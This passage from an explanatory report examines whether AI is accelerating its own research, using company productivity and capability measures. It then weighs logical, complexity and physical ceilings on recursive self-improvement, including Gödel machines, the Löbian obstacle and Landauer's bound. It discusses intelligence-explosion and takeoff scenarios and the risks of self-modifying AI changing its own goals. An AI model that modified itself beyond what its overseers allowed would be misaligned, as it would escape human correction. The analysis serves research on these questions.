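Pachocki's forecast is more relevant to RSI than the past record. The models went suddenly from modest to major results in mathematics, so Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a similarly sudden series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A new training method is harder to check than a proof, which weakens the comparison, as Pachocki partly acknowledges. But Pachocki also notes that deep learning researchers have missed simple ideas for years at a time, and an AI could find such ideas without unusually large experiments.

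### How can all these findings be true?

The findings measure different stages of AI research, at different companies and over different periods, so they look contradictory only if each is read as a measure of the overall speed of research.

| Measurement | Reported change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times as much as in 2024 | How useful the code is |
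| Anthropic employees' own estimates in the June survey | About 4 times as much output | Delays outside each person's work |
| Anthropic's capability index | About 1.9 times as fast | Skills that are hard to check |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | No significant speed-up | Models finished after the analysis |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times as fast | Gains from reinforcement learning |

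Amdahl's law shows how the largest personal estimates and METR's estimate for the company could both be right. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees with access to the best internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. But suppose the employees were right, and their own work made up 55% of the time it takes to develop a better model, with the rest perhaps spent waiting for experiments and training runs. If their work became 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the company would develop better models only about twice as fast.

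In that example, even infinitely fast employees would make the company only 2.2 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to shorten the experiments or make each one more informative. The 55% was chosen to make the two estimates agree, and nobody has published the real figure.

Google's result is consistent with this if a larger share of its development time goes to steps that AI does not yet speed up, or if its engineers use AI more for products than for research on new models. Anthropic's models may also be better at this work, or METR's estimate may be too high. METR's lowest alternative result, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from Google's steady trend.

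Epoch AI's experiment is also compatible with all of them. An assistant that cannot invent a training method can still code someone else's, find the bugs and run the comparison overnight. If human researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, such an assistant speeds up research.

### A faster rate or a rising one?

A doubling of speed is compatible with two of the outcomes described at the start, steady faster growth and a rate that keeps rising. Only the second is an intelligence explosion. METR's analysis of the index compares one period before October 2025 with one after it, and Cotra and Denain's analysis of the loss also compares two periods. Because each analysis estimates only one rate per period, it can show that progress became faster, but not whether the later rate is still rising.

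dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart to see what else would fit. The rate since October 2025 is about 29 index points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before. But the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. On that reading, part of the doubling would be a one-off gain from a new size of model, and the lasting acceleration would be smaller. A jump with no later acceleration fits less well.

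Earlier data show that a new human invention can change the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around when companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, rose in a straight line. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. Progress can therefore speed up in areas that suit a new method without speeding up everywhere.

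Researchers would need data from at least a third period to show that the rate is rising. If Anthropic's index rose by another 29 points over the next year, growth would be faster than before 2025 but steady. If it rose by 50 or 60 points, and more chips and people did not explain the increase, that would be much better evidence of an explosion. Even a constant number of points a year represents exponential growth in effective compute.

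There are early hints of a further rise. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's December data include three unreleased models, and that the November model scores well above the company's best public model. But a single model can score above the trend because it is larger or happened to combine several improvements, as Google thought Gemini 4 Argon did. A few more releases should show whether the November model started a new trend.

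Forecasts have tended to be too low. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away, but this assumes that the rate will keep rising, which the data do not yet establish. METR concludes only that a still faster acceleration is a significant risk, because it saw neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns.

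### The hardware behind the results

None of these results depended on a quantum computer. AlphaEvolve ran in Google's ordinary data centres and optimised code for the chips there. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a commercial language model, autoresearch used one graphics chip and the NanoGPT speedrun used eight. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their models on large numbers of graphics chips and similar processors. The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October also ran on classical computers.

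According to 机器之心, McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. IBM's planned Starling quantum computer would run 100 million operations. A training run of 10²⁵ operations involves 10¹⁷ times as many, although the two kinds of operation are not equivalent.

Most of Anthropic's acceleration came from better use of the same kinds of chips it already had, and it did not need a sudden improvement in ordinary hardware either. The company's training compute kept growing, but METR found that this growth had not sped up.

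## Do logic, complexity or physics set a ceiling on self-improvement?

Physics limits how much any machine can compute, so self-improvement can't be literally unbounded, but that limit is far above what today's hardware can do. Logic mainly limits what a self-improving system can prove about its own future versions. The known results about hard computing problems provide little evidence about how intelligent a machine could become.

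### A program that needs a proof before it changes

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Initially, one part of the program interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

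The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that making one of them now would give higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is would let the search continue, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite would not give higher utility. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the original search method.

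Some of these proofs could be short. Suppose a machine will run for years, and a rewrite that takes one second would make part of its proof searcher twice as fast. The machine can prove that the rewrite is worth the second it takes without calculating the exact utility of either choice.

But a Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove is useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those could be statements that a particular rewrite is useful. In practice, computing time would probably be a tighter limit. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) calls this kind of search through all possible programs theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible.

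Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, humans can't do much either. This is too strong, because engineers often adopt a change because it worked in tests. Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept changes based on five-minute training runs, without proof. Schmidhuber could answer that a machine with axioms about probability might prove that a well-tested change has higher expected utility. Somebody would still have to write axioms that connect test results to future performance, and he leaves open which ones a practical machine should start with.

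An earlier method of Schmidhuber's relied on experience. It let a program modify itself and from time to time undid the modifications that had not led to faster rewards. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 took the same approach, using programming tests in place of the Gödel machine's proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises if an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The AI needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is safe, because a more capable successor will find actions that the AI has not thought of and so can't check individually. Since both use the same axioms, the AI would be proving that its own proofs are always right.

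No consistent system of this kind can do that. If it could prove the statement "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could use the fact that 0 is not 1 to conclude that it will never prove 0 = 1. That would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Löb's theorem (1955) extends the result to all statements. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove "if this system can prove X, then X" only when it can already prove X.

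Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An AI can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms that it can prove reliable, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that a machine rewriting its own code has the same problem, since it can't confirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound.

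Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify building the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle altogether.

An AI that reasons with probabilities may not face this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them over time. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, the method now assigns that statement a probability of roughly 95% or more, except when the statement is a paradoxical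 one about the method's own future beliefs.

Demski and colleagues also sketch a proof that one kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. This agent chooses its response to every possible situation in advance, so it never has to trust a later version that might think of something new. A more realistic agent decides one case at a time, but their proof for it assumes that its decisions never work against each other. They call the resulting self-trust unjustified and are looking for a better argument.

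### What testing avoids, and what it costs

A system that improves by experiment doesn't need to prove that its reasoning is always right. It can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and keep the better one. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, nearly all of which study this kind of improvement, in which an automatic check scores each change and people audit the results. In 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning.

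Testing is less safe than proof, however. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, argues that statistical tests are unsuitable for changes that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to how an AI represents its goals. The small risk from each tested change adds up. If one in 1,000 changes that pass the tests does hidden damage, a system that makes 1,000 such changes has a 63% chance of making at least one harmful change. A proof adds no such risk if its axioms are true. The post also says its formal model is very far from how a realistic AI would work.

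Gödel's and Löb's theorems therefore make it harder to guarantee that a self-improving AI will stay safe, but they don't stop it from becoming more capable.

### Yampolskiy's case against endless improvement

Yampolskiy uses RSI much more narrowly than Ord does, to mean software that keeps getting better at improving itself without diminishing returns. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, he says that such software has not even been proven possible, and he lists many arguments against it.

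One argument for a ceiling is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into a version that can. Then the original program could solve the problem by rewriting itself and running the new version, which contradicts the assumption. So no program can produce another that solves more problems than the original can.

This argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve given any amount of time and outside help." By that definition, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. If an AI spends a year designing a successor that then solves a problem in an hour, the gain is large even if the original could eventually have solved it too. The AI may also learn from new data during that year, so the original program need not have contained the answer.

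A second argument comes from Matthew Mahoney, who measures a program's complexity by the length of its shortest description. If a program rewrites itself *n* times without outside information, the final version can be described as "start with the first program and let it rewrite itself *n* times". The only new information is *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. A million rewrites would add only about 20 bits.

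The mathematics is sound, but complexity in this sense is a poor measure of ability. The perfect chess program that Hutter described could be very short, but it would take impractically long to make its first move. A program that needs only a second per move and plays almost as well might contain little extra information and be far more useful. Real AI systems also take in information from data and experiments, which the argument excludes.

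Yampolskiy's compiler example is more convincing. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster the first time it works on its own code, 3% faster the second time and soon no faster, for a total gain of about 24%. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a compiler runs out of optimizations. A system that learns new ones could improve further, but nobody knows by how much.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a system might become too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. That would stop an AI that had to fully understand a design before improving it. But AI companies already improve models that nobody fully understands, because they can measure the results.

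### Would every self-improving AI become the same program?

Yampolskiy's convergence theory predicts that self-improving systems will end up with the same design, whatever they started from. If intelligence has an upper limit, many systems will eventually reach it. They will then try to run faster by shortening their code, until all of them find the shortest program with the maximum ability. He expects this program to resemble AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that earns the highest average reward across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. AIXI is not computable, so real systems could only approximate it.

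The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that fast code is short. The shortest program for a job is often very slow, as in the chess example, and a longer program that stores useful results in memory can be much faster. No general method exists, either, for finding the shortest program for a given job.

Yampolskiy himself notes that the systems might not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs are tied as the best, or if the systems specialise in different environments. The last exception seems likely to apply. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm can beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily. Two companies with different chips, data and customers would have good reasons to keep different designs.

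Even if the theory were right, it would describe only the end of the process. The systems could take a year or a million years to converge.

### Why hard problems make a poor ceiling

Complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems need, seems to offer a firmer limit. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, though nobody has proved it. Yampolskiy argues that, if they are right, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and better ones will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

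Faster computers help little with problems that take exponential time. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling a computer's speed lets it handle just one more variable in the same time. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more.

But this applies to solving the hardest cases exactly. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route if it can quickly find one that is 1% longer. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence, arguing that approximate solutions often need far less computation than the worst case suggests. Yampolskiy also overlooks that intelligence can be used to find better methods of approximation. And because people face the same hard problems, an AI does not have to solve cases that no one can solve in order to outperform thousands of human experts.

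Some hardness arguments also rest on assumptions that may turn out to be false. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which removed the support for arguments based on it. Arguments that assume only that P and NP differ are unaffected, because the new algorithms still need more than polynomial time. The hypothesis had gone unrefuted for 27 years, so even a widely accepted hardness assumption is an uncertain basis for predicting what a more intelligent machine could never do.

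### A floor under matrix multiplication

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a limit on matrix multiplication, the main calculation in today's AI. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for matrices with *n* rows and columns. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371. The product contains *n*² numbers, so the exponent can't be below 2, but many researchers hoped to get arbitrarily close to 2.

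OpenAI's AI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October. According to the proof of 24 November, no method can do better. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the exact floor. Any method needs at least

*n^(9/4) / 2*

multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions cost nothing.

OpenAI's proof assumes that faster matrix multiplication is possible and derives a contradiction. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring entries to find repeats. With faster matrix multiplication, many such networks could be compressed into one too small for the task. The proof checker Lean has verified the result for calculations without division, but not the full version, which allows it. Kasanmascheff also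 reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's proof.

For a matrix with 20,000 rows and columns, slightly wider than the main ones in Llama 3, the standard method needs 8 trillion multiplications. The floor is about 2.4 billion, which doesn't rule out a method that needs up to about 3,400 times fewer. No known method comes close to that at this size. There is a gap even for matrices with four rows and columns, where the floor is 12 multiplications, Strassen's method needs 49, and a method AlphaEvolve found in 2025 needs 48.

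The exponent describes how the number of steps grows as matrices become extremely large. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* notes that real speed also depends on constant factors, memory access, parallel processing and hardware design. A method with fewer multiplications can run slower on a chip if it moves more numbers in and out of memory. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* also says the result will not suddenly make AI tools faster.

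The floor also does not set a minimum amount of computation for intelligence. It applies to exact products, whereas AI models work with rounded numbers and may tolerate cruder approximations. A better model might also do the same job with smaller matrices or fewer matrix multiplications.

Proofs that a problem needs this much computation are rare. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found another result inside OpenAI's proof, which nobody has yet fully checked by computer. The result states that a general circuit needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* logic gates to check a list of length *n* for repeats, where *a* is some positive number. Even if *a* were 1, the minimum for a list of a million entries would be only about 20 gates per entry. Before this, researchers could not prove that general circuits for comparable problems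 need more gates than a fixed multiple of the input length.

### How much could a kilogram of matter compute?

Physical limits are firmer because no algorithm can get round them. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most

*4E/h*

clearly distinguishable states per second, where *h* is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. A computer has to change state to perform an operation, so its energy limits its speed.

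In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. By Einstein's formula *E = mc²*, a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains large models, performs roughly 10¹⁶. If it also weighs about a kilogram, it could in principle become 5 × 10³⁴ times as fast, or about 115 doublings.

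Engineers are unlikely to get near that figure, because Lloyd's computer would have to use all of its mass as energy for computing and would be hotter than the centre of the Sun.

A closer limit comes from heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT ln 2*

of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An accelerator that uses 1,000 watts for 10¹⁶ operations a second spends 10⁻¹³ joules on each. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits (an illustrative figure), Landauer's bound allows the same power to support about 33,000 times as many operations, or 15 more doublings. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

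Quantum computers are subject to the same limits. Margolus and Levitin derived their speed limit from quantum mechanics, and it applies to any physical system. Quantum gates don't erase information, but error correction does, because the machine has to reset some of its qubits after each round of checks. A quantum computer may need fewer operations for certain problems, but it can't perform more operations per second with the same energy.

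Physics therefore sets a ceiling on hardware, but the distance to that ceiling does not determine how quickly a self-improving system would approach it. The table below compares four rates of improvement. The first is the recent growth in computation per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year, which I use as a rough guide to chip speed.

| Time for each doubling | Ten doublings | 115 doublings |
|---|---|---|
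| About 20 months | 17 years | about 200 years |
| One month | 10 months | 9.6 years |
| One week | 10 weeks | 2.2 years |
| Two years at first, then half as long each time | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

The last row is Yudkowsky's series, which would need a loop with no minimum generation time. In the other rows, the same ceiling is between two years and two centuries away.

If going from human-level to far superhuman AI took a thousandfold increase in computing power, it would use only ten of the 115 doublings. That would fit within even the 15 doublings that Landauer's bound allows in the example, without extra chips or better software. A takeoff could end long before hardware approached a physical limit, or stall far below one because ideas had become too hard to find.
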